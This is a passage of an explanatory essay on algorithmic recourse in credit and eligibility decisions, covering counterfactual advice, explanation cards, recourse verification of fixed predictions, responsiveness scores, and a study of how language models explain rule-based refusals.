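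A degree helps to cause the skill the company wants, whereas GitHub activity is an effect of it. König and colleagues compared methods in five kinds of artificial data and in a model of college admissions based on real student records. They retrained each model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactual explanations and for a method that accounts for causal links but still aims only to change the prediction. Advice that aimed to make people better qualified kept its acceptance rate in every setting. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes and assumed that everyone who got advice followed it, so the size of the drop doesn't predict what would happen at a real lender.

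Advice to change a cause of the outcome can also go wrong. In an example by König and colleagues, the model accepts every applicant with a degree, and 55% of them are suitable for the job. Every refused applicant lacks both a degree and GitHub activity, and in this example those without GitHub activity are less able to work independently. If the refused applicants all get degrees, only about 18% of them will be suitable. Once they make up a fifth of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone who looks like them on paper, including graduates the original model accepted.

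These results apply to responsiveness scores, because a feature can score highly by changing the prediction even if it doesn't make the person more likely to repay. In the earlier credit example from Cheon and colleagues, the highest-scoring feature is multiple credit lines, but opening another one probably does little to make someone a more reliable borrower. If lenders advised thousands of people to do this, the feature would probably soon stop predicting repayment.

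When places are limited, success also depends on who else applies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) presents a method for this setting that accounts for how its own recommendations change the applicant pool and aims to keep those recommendations valid for a period chosen in advance. There is a trade-off between how long the advice lasts and how feasible it is to follow. None of these three papers measures how long a real lender's advice stays valid.

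### Explanation cards

If advice holds only under certain conditions, the lender could state those conditions in the letter. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who provides an automated explanation should attach a plain-language card stating what the recipient may and may not conclude from it.

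In one example, a 32-year-old loan applicant earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her the loan and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a higher income won't hurt, that a balance above $14,000 is as good as exactly $14,000, and that being two years older won't matter. None of these assumptions follows from the bank's counterfactual suggestion, but the bank can check them all.

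For a sample card, Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. The applicant learns that she should open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks in it, and that this advice holds as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credit make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might. The card therefore includes what she should leave alone, which Barocas and colleagues found missing from ordinary explanations.

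According to the card, similar applicants younger than 26.5 get the same decision and the same advice. A 26-year-old can't tell from this whether the advice would still hold after their next birthday, so even a carefully drafted card can leave a practical question open. The example is also easy to summarize because a single decision tree consists of explicit thresholds. A boosted model with hundreds of trees would be harder. In a complicated model, the advice may hold only within a tiny region. It would be useful to learn this from a card, but the applicant would still have no dependable advice.

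The card describes the current model, so it offers no protection against retraining unless the lender adds a promise. Günther and colleagues also did not test whether people understand the cards and draw fewer wrong conclusions with them, which they leave to future work.

### Several reasons that are each enough

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home that it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explains that the family's assets are above the limit. This explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but it doesn't mention the home. The family reduces its assets, applies again, and is refused because of the home.

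*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) opens with this case. It studies the explanations that language models write when a rule-based system turns down a request. Because the rules are fixed, one can calculate exactly whether acting on an explanation could change the decision. Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. Without that last condition, a model could get credit for telling a student to apply for a different grant.

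In this study, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it misses a reason, that reason stays in force and the refusal stands. Mathematicians call this a hitting-set condition because the cited facts must "hit" every set. Citing a single reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

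The older applicant in the age-and-savings example is in the same position as the family, except that the family can change both facts.

Arunkumar wrote out seven rule systems as programs. Three contain eligibility rules for US benefits, and four control access to computer systems. For each, he counted every combination of facts that leads to a refusal.

| Rule system | Refused combinations | With two or more reasons | Of these: no single reason gives recourse | Of these: no recourse at all |
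|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% | 45% |
| Federal student aid (Title IV) | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing (HUD) | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% | 86% |
| Document sharing (Cedar) | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% | 15% |
| Code repository (Cedar) | 336 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Approved software sources (Gatekeeper) | 448 | 192 | 100% | 0% |
| Privileged containers (Gatekeeper) | 276 | 56 | 100% | 0% |

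The last column treats facts such as citizenship as immutable. The code repository is the exception because all its reasons involve the person's role, so changing roles can resolve them all at once. The counts weight every combination of facts equally, however rare, so they do not show how many real applicants have several reasons against them.

The study then tested 20 language models, from small ones that run on ordinary hardware to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and scored 141,750 explanations. The models saw the rules, the request and the decision, and the standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model picked out the facts that each explanation cited as reasons. Arunkumar labelled a sample of 200 by hand, and his labels led to the same verdict about recourse as the model's 95% of the time.

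The main question was whether a check for correctness can identify the explanations that give recourse. The study measured this by AUROC, the probability that the check ranks a randomly chosen explanation with recourse above a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the smaller models, the check scored 0.93 when there was only one reason for the refusal and 0.49 when there were several. Of the explanations that cited one true reason completely, 37% gave the person no way to reverse the decision by changing the cited facts.

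Language models acting as judges also missed the problem when asked whether the reasons were true, and rated between 84% and 89% of explanations highly. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but a weaker judge scored only 0.67. An organisation that audits its letters only for accuracy could therefore miss this failure almost entirely, but might catch it by asking whether acting on the explanation would work.

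With the standard prompt, the most capable models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, and the smallest in 23% to 70%. Letting models reason before answering helped a lot. But when a refusal had four or more reasons, the most capable models averaged 84%, and the smaller models reached 43% even when the prompt asked for every rule. A valid explanation in these cases had to change 4.5 facts on average, more than the four reasons a US credit letter customarily lists.

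Asking a model to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. Asking it to name every rule that caused the refusal improved all 14 models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. However, the explanations got longer, and for most of the small models a larger share of the facts cited were irrelevant to the refusal. The most reliable method was to compute the complete list of reasons from the rules and give it to the model. Three small models that received this list gave recourse 95% of the time on average.

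Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, since it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even if the explanation recommends a different one. Arunkumar tested the specific changes that three small models proposed when asked for advice against the rules. The proposed changes reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid.

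The numbers don't carry over directly to lending. A credit model usually lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, so one large improvement may outweigh several problems, whereas other strengths can't make up for failing a rule about home ownership. But a loan applicant with joint recourse faces much the same problem as the family, because she responds to a letter that names one true reason by making a change that isn't enough.

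Responsiveness scores would detect this. Reducing assets or selling the home would not by itself get the family into public housing, so both features would score zero and neither could appear on the list. The family would avoid the misleading advice and receive the warning that Cheon and colleagues propose for people with joint recourse. But it can't act on that warning without knowing which features to change. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason, or at least disclose that there is more than one. The full list of reasons would be more useful here, because money from selling the home might count towards the asset limit, and the family would have to plan the two changes together.

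## How can one tell that no change would help?

To follow the proposal by Cheon and colleagues, a lender must distinguish applicants with joint recourse, like the family applying for public housing, from those with fixed predictions, whom no change would help. The lender can show that an applicant has recourse by finding one change that would succeed, but to show that she has none, it must rule out every combination of changes she could make.

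### How accurate models produce fixed predictions

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender with records of 150 past borrowers. The lender knows only whether each borrower had applied before and whether they were 60 or over. The most accurate model approves an applicant if most past borrowers with the same two characteristics repaid.

| Group | People | Repaid | Decision |
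|---|---|---|---|
| First application, under 60 | 35 | 25 | Approve |
| First application, 60 or over | 36 | 25 | Approve |
| Applied before, under 60 | 37 | 25 | Approve |
| Applied before, 60 or over | 42 | 15 | Refuse |

The 42 people in the last row can't become younger or erase their earlier application, so their predictions are fixed, even though 15 of them repaid. A 62-year-old who applies for the first time gets a loan, but the model will refuse her every time she applies after that.

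This happens because training optimizes a model's accuracy on people as they are now, without accounting for what they could change. In this example, the lender can remove the fixed predictions only by approving all 42 people, since none of them can move to another group. That would raise its mistakes from 48 to 60 in 150 decisions. Dropping either feature would have the same result, because the most accurate model using only the other feature approves everyone.

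The lender may never learn that some of the 42 would have repaid. Kothari and colleagues point out that lenders have repayment data only for people they have lent to. A lender that refuses a whole group therefore gets no new evidence about it.

To find fixed predictions, a lender has to run the model on the files that people could reach by changing what they can. Looking only for people with nothing to change would miss the older applicant in the age-and-savings example, who can save more but whose prediction is fixed too.

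Fixed predictions are desirable in some models, such as a platform's filter for malicious content, which should keep rejecting that content whatever superficial changes the sender makes. But Kothari and colleagues argue that fixed predictions in lending and hiring shut people out of credit and work.

### Actionability constraints and reachable sets

To work out which files a person could reach, someone first has to write down how each feature can change. These rules are the actionability constraints. Kothari and colleagues describe a person by a list of feature values, x, and a change by a list of amounts, a, one for each feature. The person's new file is x + a. Each rule then becomes a condition on a:

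| Rule in words | Rule in symbols |
|---|---|
| The number of dependents does not change | a_j = 0 |
| "Has applied before" can go from no (0) to yes (1) but not back | a_j ≥ 0 |
| The number of accounts is a whole number from 0 to 10 | x_j + a_j ∈ {0, 1, …, 10} |
| A person is either married or single | (x_j + a_j) + (x_k + a_k) = 1, each term 0 or 1 |
| A longer account history (j) means a higher age (k) | a_j ≤ a_k |

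The last rule is causal, because people get older as they keep an account open. It works in only one direction, since people can also get older without having an account.

A causal rule linking two features can decide whether someone has recourse. Suppose a lender refuses everyone aged 60 or over and requires two years of account history. A 59-year-old has just opened her first account. If the lender treats account history as independent of age, it will conclude that she can qualify by waiting two years. But she will be 61 by then, so if the lender includes the causal rule, it will find that her prediction is fixed.

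All the changes that satisfy the rules form the person's action set, A(x), which includes doing nothing. The files that these changes lead to form the reachable set:

$$R_A(x)=\{x+a \mid a\in A(x)\}$$

In the example with 150 borrowers, a first-time applicant under 60 can eventually reach all four groups. Someone 60 or older who has applied before can only stay in her current group.

### Checking every reachable file

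Kothari and colleagues call their procedure recourse verification. A program starts from the applicant's present file and looks for the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints. Each search is an integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. The program adds the resulting file to a list, excludes that change, and searches again. When the software proves that no permitted change is left, the list is the complete reachable set.

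The lender then runs its model f on every file in the list, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. There are three possible answers:

$$\text{Recourse}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } f(x')=1 \text{ for at least one listed file } x'\\ \text{no} & \text{if } f(x')=0 \text{ for every listed file and the list is complete}\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } f(x')=0 \text{ for every listed file but the list is incomplete}\end{cases}$$

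The option to abstain keeps the lender from treating an unfinished search as proof.

Reachable sets grow exponentially with the number of features. Twenty independent yes/no features give more than a million files. To keep the task manageable, the program divides the features into groups that no constraint connects, lists the possible values of each group separately, and combines the lists. It can also start with a partial list for each person and complete it only if the model approves none of the files on it. The reachable set depends on the constraints and not on the model, so a lender can build it once and use it to compare many models.

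Sometimes the lender can prove that an applicant has recourse without running the model on her reachable set. Suppose 200 people in the lender's data repaid their loans and have files that the applicant could reach. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 200 repayers in the whole dataset, it must approve at least one of those 200, and she can get the loan by changing her file to match that person's.

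The procedure can establish with certainty that no change would help only when the features are discrete, such as yes/no answers and whole numbers. No program can list every value of a continuous feature, but a lender can sample them, as Cheon and colleagues did for givemecredit. Because the sample can miss a narrow range of values that would succeed, finding none makes it only probable that no change would help.

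### Why a failed search is not proof

Most recourse software is meant to find a good change for a person, not to show that none exists. Kothari and colleagues identify two ways it can fail. In a loophole, the software suggests a change that violates the actionability constraints, such as one that would require someone to be both married and single. In a blindspot, it finds no change for a person who does have recourse.

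They tested two existing tools on three public credit datasets: heloc (5,842 applicants for home equity credit lines), German credit (1,000 people), and givemecredit. One of the tools, DiCE, generates several counterfactual explanations for any type of model. The percentages below are shares of the people each model refused.

| Dataset | Model | Fixed predictions | DiCE loopholes | DiCE blindspots |
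|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| heloc | XGBoost | 22.3% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| heloc | Random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German credit | Random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| givemecredit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
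| givemecredit | XGBoost | 16.5% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| givemecredit | Random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |

With XGBoost on heloc, DiCE suggested a change for 57.3% of the refused applicants. The change was impossible for 42.1% of all refused applicants, so only about 15% got a suggestion they could act on, although almost 78% had recourse. DiCE gave the remaining 42.7% an error message saying that it had found no counterfactuals. About half of these people had fixed predictions, but the message didn't show which ones.

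The other tool, AR, works only with linear models. When the constraints apply to each feature separately, it can prove that no change will work, but it can't handle constraints that connect features. It had almost no blindspots, but its loophole rate was about 41% on both heloc and givemecredit and 2.2% on German credit.

Kothari and colleagues consider loopholes more dangerous than blindspots because a lender could send out impossible advice without noticing the error. Some loopholes are easy to spot, but with XGBoost on the heloc dataset, about 27% of people received a suggestion that changed five or more features at once, which is hard to check by eye.

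The share of fixed predictions in the table also varies a great deal between models. On heloc, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate, but the share of refused applicants with fixed predictions was 9 percentage points higher for the random forest. A lender could have spared some applicants a fixed prediction by choosing XGBoost, without losing accuracy. On givemecredit, the random forest had almost no fixed predictions but was noticeably less accurate, so the lender would have to choose between accuracy and fewer fixed predictions.

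### Finding whole groups with fixed predictions

Checking applicants one at a time reveals nothing about people who have not applied yet. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) look instead for confined regions, parts of the feature space where everyone has a fixed prediction. They call a region responsive if everyone in it has recourse. Their method, ReVer, describes each confined region by a range for each feature, for example "male and aged 21 to 25".

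ReVer relies on a result about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. Take the applicant who was 40 points short at the lender that adds up points. She can gain c points by clearing her card balances and r points from a raise, with these limits:

$$c\le 15,\qquad r\le 12,\qquad c+r\ge 40$$

The limits on c and r imply that c + r is at most 27, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least 40. According to Farkas' lemma, one can derive a similar contradiction from any set of linear inequalities that has no solution, by multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up to get something impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are a certificate that no solution exists.

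The same proof applies to anyone with these limits who is more than 27 points short, including people the lender has never seen. ReVer searches for the largest region and its certificate at the same time.

The lemma assumes that quantities can take fractional values, but some features, such as marital status, cannot. Lawless and colleagues prove that for many common constraints, allowing fractions never makes a confined region look as if it had recourse. For the remaining constraints, they fix the values of a few features and solve each case separately, which required only four cases for the heloc dataset.

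They tested ReVer on logistic regression models for three datasets, heloc, givemecredit and twitterbot, the last of which is for detecting automated accounts. Each region consisted of people with the same immutable features, such as age and number of dependents. For comparison, they also looked at the people in the training data who fell within each region, and called the region responsive if all of them had recourse.

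| Dataset | Regions | Everyone has recourse | Nobody has recourse | Mixed | Training data wrongly suggested that everyone has recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 155 | 54.2% | 0% | 45.8% | 37.4% |
| givemecredit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| twitterbot | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |

These error rates overstate how badly the point-by-point check would do in practice, because ReVer counts any possible person, however unusual. Lawless and colleagues also looked for real people with fixed predictions in the half of the data they had set aside. Only 1.9% of all regions on heloc and 3.1% on givemecredit contained such people despite being declared responsive by the check. On twitterbot the figure stayed at 15%, which is three regions. These rates rose on all three datasets when the people in the training data differed systematically from those who came later.

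A simpler method, drawing 100 imaginary people at random from each region, also did fairly well. It wrongly cleared 12.3% of the heloc regions and none in the other datasets. But on twitterbot it declared four of the 20 regions confined even though each contained someone with recourse.

ReVer took less than five seconds per region on average. Its main limitation is that it works only for linear models. Lawless and colleagues say that tree ensembles, including boosted trees, would produce problems too large to solve. The results can also be unwieldy, since searching the whole feature space for confined regions turned up at least 100 in every dataset.

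Because ReVer needs only the model and a description of the population, outsiders can use it when the data are confidential. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a published scoring system that Pennsylvania uses in sentencing. The system adds up points for 37 features and rates an offender as low risk if the total is below five. They held age and gender fixed but let everything else vary, including criminal history. ReVer found two groups that could never be rated low risk, and the researchers give men aged 21 to 25 as an example. People can't actually change their criminal history, but letting it vary strengthens the result because it shows that age and gender alone are enough to rule out a low-risk rating.

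### The liver-allocation example

Lawless and colleagues also mention a model that helps to allocate donor livers in the United Kingdom. They write that the model prevented all young patients, "no matter how ill", from receiving a transplant, and cite a 2023 article in the *Financial Times*. They did not test this model with ReVer, and the evidence does not support a claim that strong.

The model is the Transplant Benefit Score, which came into use in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, explains that each liver goes first to the named patient predicted to gain the most survival from it. The score combines 21 facts about the patient, including age, with seven about the donor.

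The score strongly favours older patients. At a Scottish transplant unit, patients aged 25 to 49 typically scored about half as much as equally ill patients aged 60 or over. Many of the younger patients would have needed to become extremely ill before an offer was likely. But their scores rose with the severity of their illness, so their age alone did not rule out an offer.

A low score also doesn't rule out a transplant by another route. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the scheme mainly covers livers from donors who have died of brain death. Livers donated after circulatory death go to a transplant centre rather than a named patient. They accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Super-urgent patients and those with certain less common conditions have separate routes.

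Younger patients still have a serious complaint. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, objects that the score counts only five years of survival after a transplant and so understates the benefit to younger people. However, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplantation did not fall. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* says that an official review is complete and will be implemented.

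The liver score is therefore better evidence of a heavy disadvantage based on age than of a confined region. Recourse is also an odd goal here, because a patient usually raises their score by getting sicker.

### When the constraints are wrong

The answers from recourse verification are only as good as the constraints. If these allow changes that a person can't really make, her reachable set is too large. If they forbid changes that she can make, it is too small. The consequences differ:

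| Answer | If the constraints allow too much | If the constraints forbid too much |
|---|---|---|
| She has recourse | May be false | True |
| Her prediction is fixed | True | May be false |

Kothari and colleagues recommend using only inherent constraints, which hold for everyone, such as the rule that nobody gets younger. Each applicant also faces limits of her own, so she can make only some of the changes that the lender checks. If the model would refuse her after every change checked, no change open to her would help. But if the model would approve her after one of those changes, she may still be unable to make it. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that such an audit can flag a harmful model but can't certify that a model is safe. Cheon and colleagues likewise call their recourse figures "best-case estimates".

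Inherent constraints can leave out large limits on what a person can change. Kothari and colleagues' rules for givemecredit allow anyone's monthly income to rise above 10,000, so an applicant who earns 2,500 would count as having recourse if the model would approve her at 10,000. The rules for German credit assume that anyone can find a guarantor, including people who know nobody willing to take on the risk.

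Other rules on the same lists seem too strict. The German credit rules don't let applicants change the amount or length of the loan, although many people could ask for a smaller one. Holding these features fixed is reasonable if the aim is to get the loan the person originally requested. But if the aim is to get some credit, the rules will classify people as having no recourse when they could have been approved for a smaller loan.

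The rules also treat time inconsistently. The German credit rules let a person spend up to seven years at the same address and get older in the meantime, while the givemecredit rules don't let age increase at all, even if the model would approve a 24-year-old once she turned 25. Whether a prediction is fixed depends on how long the person has to change it, and these rules set no common deadline.

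The printed givemecredit rules also contain a contradiction. One list allows the features for real-estate loans and for other loans and credit lines only to increase, while another allows them only to decrease. If the software enforced both rules, nobody could change these features. The person in Cheon and colleagues' credit example would then lose one of their two ways to get the loan, and someone who could get it only by opening a new credit line would appear to have a fixed prediction. The contradiction may exist only in the paper, but it shows how easily such an error could arise.

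A set of rules can be both too loose and too strict, as the German credit rules are with guarantors and loan amounts. Neither a "yes" nor a "no" is then certain for a particular person.

### Who writes the constraints

In practice, the people who build the model would probably write the constraints, using the document that defines each feature. Kothari and colleagues suggest stating the constraints in ordinary language so that people without technical training can challenge them. If people disagree about a constraint, the lender can repeat the check with only the constraints that everyone accepts. If the prediction is still fixed, it is fixed whether or not the disputed constraints are correct.

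Removing rules is a good way to settle disputes about fixed predictions, but not about whether someone has recourse, because it can only make recourse look more common. When Kothari and colleagues ran AR on the heloc dataset with only the simplest rules, such as which features can never change and which values are valid, it suggested a change for 99.9% of the people whom logistic regression had refused. Adding rules about which direction features can change lowered this to 85.9%. Under the full set of rules, only 77.8% actually had recourse.

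A lender could therefore make a model look better by leaving inconvenient rules off the list. If it owed explanations only to people with recourse, it could also declare too many features unchangeable, since each one may reduce the number of people it has to give an explanation. Someone other than the lender would need to check the list for both kinds of error.

That reviewer would have to read each rule's formula as well as its wording, because the computer enforces only the formula. For example, Kothari and colleagues state in words the rule that people without a job work zero hours a week. Their printed formula swaps the two features, so it would allow an unemployed person to work 40 hours. Lawless and colleagues reprint the same formula.

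Even a perfect list of inherent constraints can't show that a particular person has recourse. The lender would also have to ask applicants about their own limits. Kothari and colleagues point to GAM Coach, an interactive tool for exploring recourse, as an example of a suitable interface. An applicant would need to say which features she could change, by how much and by when, and whether one change would affect another. Software would have to turn her answers into constraints and compute a reachable set for her alone.

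An applicant's answers might not be reliable. She may not know whether she could get a raise, or may not want to tell a lender that she has no prospect of earning more. If she is too pessimistic about which features she can change, her prediction could also be wrongly judged fixed.

Asking these questions would also disclose much of what the lender might later withhold under the recourse-only rule. The lender can't ask an applicant whether she can reduce her credit utilization or lengthen her account history without revealing that it considers those features.

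## How would explanations be restricted to people who have recourse?

Once a lender has rules about which changes are possible, it can take one feature at a time, run its model on the versions of an applicant's file that could result from changing that feature, and count the approvals. Cheon and colleagues use this count to decide which features to name in the letter and who should get a list of reasons.

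### The responsiveness score

For an applicant with file x, let A_j(x) be the set of feasible changes to feature j. Each change a includes any side effects on other features, and doing nothing doesn't count as a change. If f is the lender's model and 1 stands for approval, the responsiveness score of feature j is

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=1 \,\big|\, a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

This is the share of feasible changes to the feature that would get the applicant approved. A feature that she can't change scores zero.

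Cheon and colleagues illustrate the score with a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. She can pay off loans or find a guarantor, but she can't change her age.

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | Refuse |
| Pay off one loan | 2 | No | Approve |
| Pay off two loans | 1 | No | Refuse |
| Pay off all three loans | 0 | No | Approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | Approve |

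Two of the three possible changes to her loans succeed, so loans score 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature succeeds, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. Her letter would list the missing guarantor first and the number of loans second.

She gets the new loan if she pays off one loan before reapplying, but not if she pays off two. The score of 2/3 shows that one of the three options fails, but not which one, and the letter wouldn't include the score anyway. The lender has already worked out the decision for each number of loans she could pay off, so it could tell her to pay off exactly one.

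### Every feasible change counts equally

The score is the probability that a change to the feature would succeed if the applicant picked at random from all feasible changes, each equally likely. Cheon and colleagues call a list based on these scores optimal for letters that don't say how much to change, because naming the highest-scoring feature gives the person the best chance of approval. This is true if the person picks at random, but real applicants are more likely to try small changes than large ones. Few would pay off all their loans before checking whether paying off one was enough.

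Equal weighting also favours yes/no features. A yes/no feature can change in only one way, so it scores 0 or 1 unless the side effects of that change vary. If finding a guarantor would work, that feature goes to the top of the list, however hard a guarantor is to find.

When a feature is an amount, its score depends on the limits the lender sets for it. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and uses 99% of her available credit. She could get the loan by earning at least $10,000 a month or by bringing her utilization below 50%. Cheon and colleagues say that a lender can use loose limits that fit everyone, such as an income between zero and a billion. Almost every income in that range is above $10,000, so income would score more than 99.99%. Utilization would score about 50%, so the letter would list income first. If the lender capped monthly income at $12,000 instead, income would score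 17% and utilization would come first, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

Cheon and colleagues also describe the score as an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness, provided that the rules include only limits that apply to everyone. They are right about whether a feature can help at all, but wrong about the share of changes that succeed, which can rise when a person's own limits are added. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, her only feasible change to that feature succeeds, and its score rises from 2/3 to 1.

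The effect can be large in practice. A follow-up, *Statistical Inference for Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), looked for a model that could detect automated social media accounts and that their owners couldn't easily fool. The researchers counted an account as able to evade detection if at least 5% of the changes open to it would make the model class it as human. When they first checked this, using simplified rules that allowed some impossible changes, none of the accounts that the chosen model flagged in the test data met this standard. Under the exact rules, 57.1% did. The simplified rules allowed every change that the exact rules allowed, so the successful changes were still there, but they made up a smaller share of the total.

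This makes it difficult to set a minimum score. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could name only features that score above a minimum, which would exclude features that almost never work. But whether a feature passes could depend on how generously someone set its limits.

### Cost-weighted and robust scores

If applicants find some changes harder than others, the lender could take this into account. Cheon and colleagues propose a cost-weighted score that is meant to highlight the features that are easiest to change:

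$$\mu_j^{\text{cost}}(x)=\sum_{a\in A_j(x)}\text{cost}(a;x)\cdot\mathbb{1}[f(x+a)=1]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals one if the change succeeds and zero otherwise, so the formula adds up the effort of all the changes that would work. It doesn't do what they want. Suppose that paying off each loan takes the 24-year-old one unit of effort and finding a guarantor takes two. Two of the loan changes succeed, so loans score 1 + 3 = 4, and the guarantor scores 2. A lender that looks for the lowest total would recommend the guarantor, although paying off one loan is half as hard. Loans score worse because the total includes a harder change that she could ignore. Looking for the highest total would be no better, since that favors harder changes. Comparing the easiest successful change for each feature would avoid both problems, and the lender would then know how much to change as well as which feature.

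The robust score is for applicants whose other features may shift while they are working on one. It is the lowest score a feature could have after any small shift in the others, up to a limit the lender chooses. Take an applicant who has 95 points at the lender that approves at 100, and who could get a raise worth up to 12 points. A raise worth at least five points would get her approved, so her income scores 7/12, or 58%. If changes in her other features could lower her total by up to three points, she may need a raise worth eight, and the robust score is 33%. If they could lower it by seven, she may need all 12, and the robust score is zero.

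A lender that ranked features by robust scores would give more dependable advice. But if it also used those scores to decide who gets a list of features, this last applicant wouldn't get one, even though a raise would probably get her the loan if the rest of her file stayed the same.

### Enumeration and sampling

Cheon and colleagues give two ways to compute the scores. When the feature and everything it affects are discrete, a program can enumerate the reachable files by applying the repeated search that Kothari and colleagues use for recourse verification to one feature at a time. For each possible new value of the feature, the program finds every set of side effects that the rules permit. This takes much less work than listing every combination of changes, since 20 independent yes/no features allow only 20 single-feature changes.

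For continuous features, the program estimates the score by sampling. It draws a new value at random from the range allowed for the feature, draws any side effects, and checks whether the result satisfies the rules that link features. If not, it discards the result and draws again. Once it has enough valid files, it runs the model on them and takes the share of them that the model approves as the estimated score.

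Enumeration and sampling can weight changes differently. Suppose one change to a feature has a single possible side effect and another has nine. Enumeration gives each of the ten resulting files the same weight, so the second change gets 90% of the weight in the score. Sampling picks between the two changes first, so each gets half. This can affect the order of the list, but not whether a feature belongs on it.

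Sampling can also miss changes that work. If a share ε of feasible changes would succeed, the probability that n random draws all fail is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below α, the lender needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With both ε and α at 1%, this comes to 459 draws. Cheon and colleagues use an approximate formula and get 461. If all 461 draws fail, the lender can be 99% confident that less than 1% of feasible changes would succeed.

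A feature with an estimated score of zero may still be responsive. If one change in a thousand would work, there is a 63% chance that 461 draws will miss every change that works. This matters most for amounts with very loose limits, like those in the givemecredit case study.

Random sampling can miss a responsive feature, but it can't put an unresponsive one on the list, because a single success proves that the feature is responsive under the lender's rules. Under the recourse-only rule, missing a responsive feature may leave the applicant with no list at all. To avoid this, a lender would need to take many more draws before concluding that a score was zero. It would need about 4,600 to detect a share of one in a thousand with 99% confidence.

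### Statistical guarantees and the burden of proof

The 2025 follow-up extends the idea from single features to any set of changes, and allows side effects to be uncertain. For example, suppose half of all raises come from changing jobs, and the applicant with 95 points would lose eight of them by doing so. A raise adds at most 12 points, so if she changed jobs to get one, she would reach at most 99 and still not be approved. Her income score therefore falls from 58% to 29%. The accuracy of the new score depends on the lender's estimate of how she would get the raise.

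Cheon, Stewart and colleagues replace the approximate confidence intervals with exact ones. In their example of choosing features for an adverse action notice, a lender needs 402 draws per feature to estimate a score to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and 1,574 to estimate it to within 2.5. Smaller samples can be enough for some purposes. On the German credit data, where they could enumerate the true answers, 30 draws per person gave an average error of 4.2 percentage points. They also used these draws to test whether fewer than 10% of a person's feasible changes would succeed, and 97.9% of the positive results were correct.

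They also tested a model trained on the records of 29,400 people released from prison in New York. It predicted that 18,614 people in the training data would be rearrested within three years. The researchers classed 15,986 (86%) of these predictions as fixed, meaning that they would not change even if the person's criminal history were cleared. Everyone under 18 had a fixed prediction.

But the test used only 20 draws per person. By the paper's own formula, it needed at least 29 draws for its stated threshold of 10%, and 299 for the 1% threshold used to define a fixed prediction. If 5% of the possible changes would have worked for someone, 20 draws would miss all of them 36% of the time, so the 86% figure may be too high. A later version of the paper has a similar problem in its test of the UK liver-allocation model, which uses 30 draws with a threshold of 1%.

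The later version, retitled *Responsiveness Verification*, adds a way to deal with disagreements about the rules. The lender repeats the test under every plausible set of rules. The lender can then "flag" a prediction if the test finds it unresponsive under at least one set, or "certify" the result only if the test gives the same result under all of them. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues would use flagging to look for people a lending model shuts out, and certification to check that nobody can game a model.

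Flagging makes sense for finding problems with a model, because a false alarm only leads someone to take another look. It would be a poor way to decide who gets a letter with reasons, since a single overly strict set of rules could leave an applicant with nothing. A lender that wants to withhold the reasons should have to certify that no change would help, so it can't simply use the results of a safety audit to decide whom to tell.

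### Who gets a list

Once the lender has the scores, its letter lists the features that score above zero, highest first, up to the customary four. If fewer than four qualify, the letter lists only those, and if none do, it contains no list.

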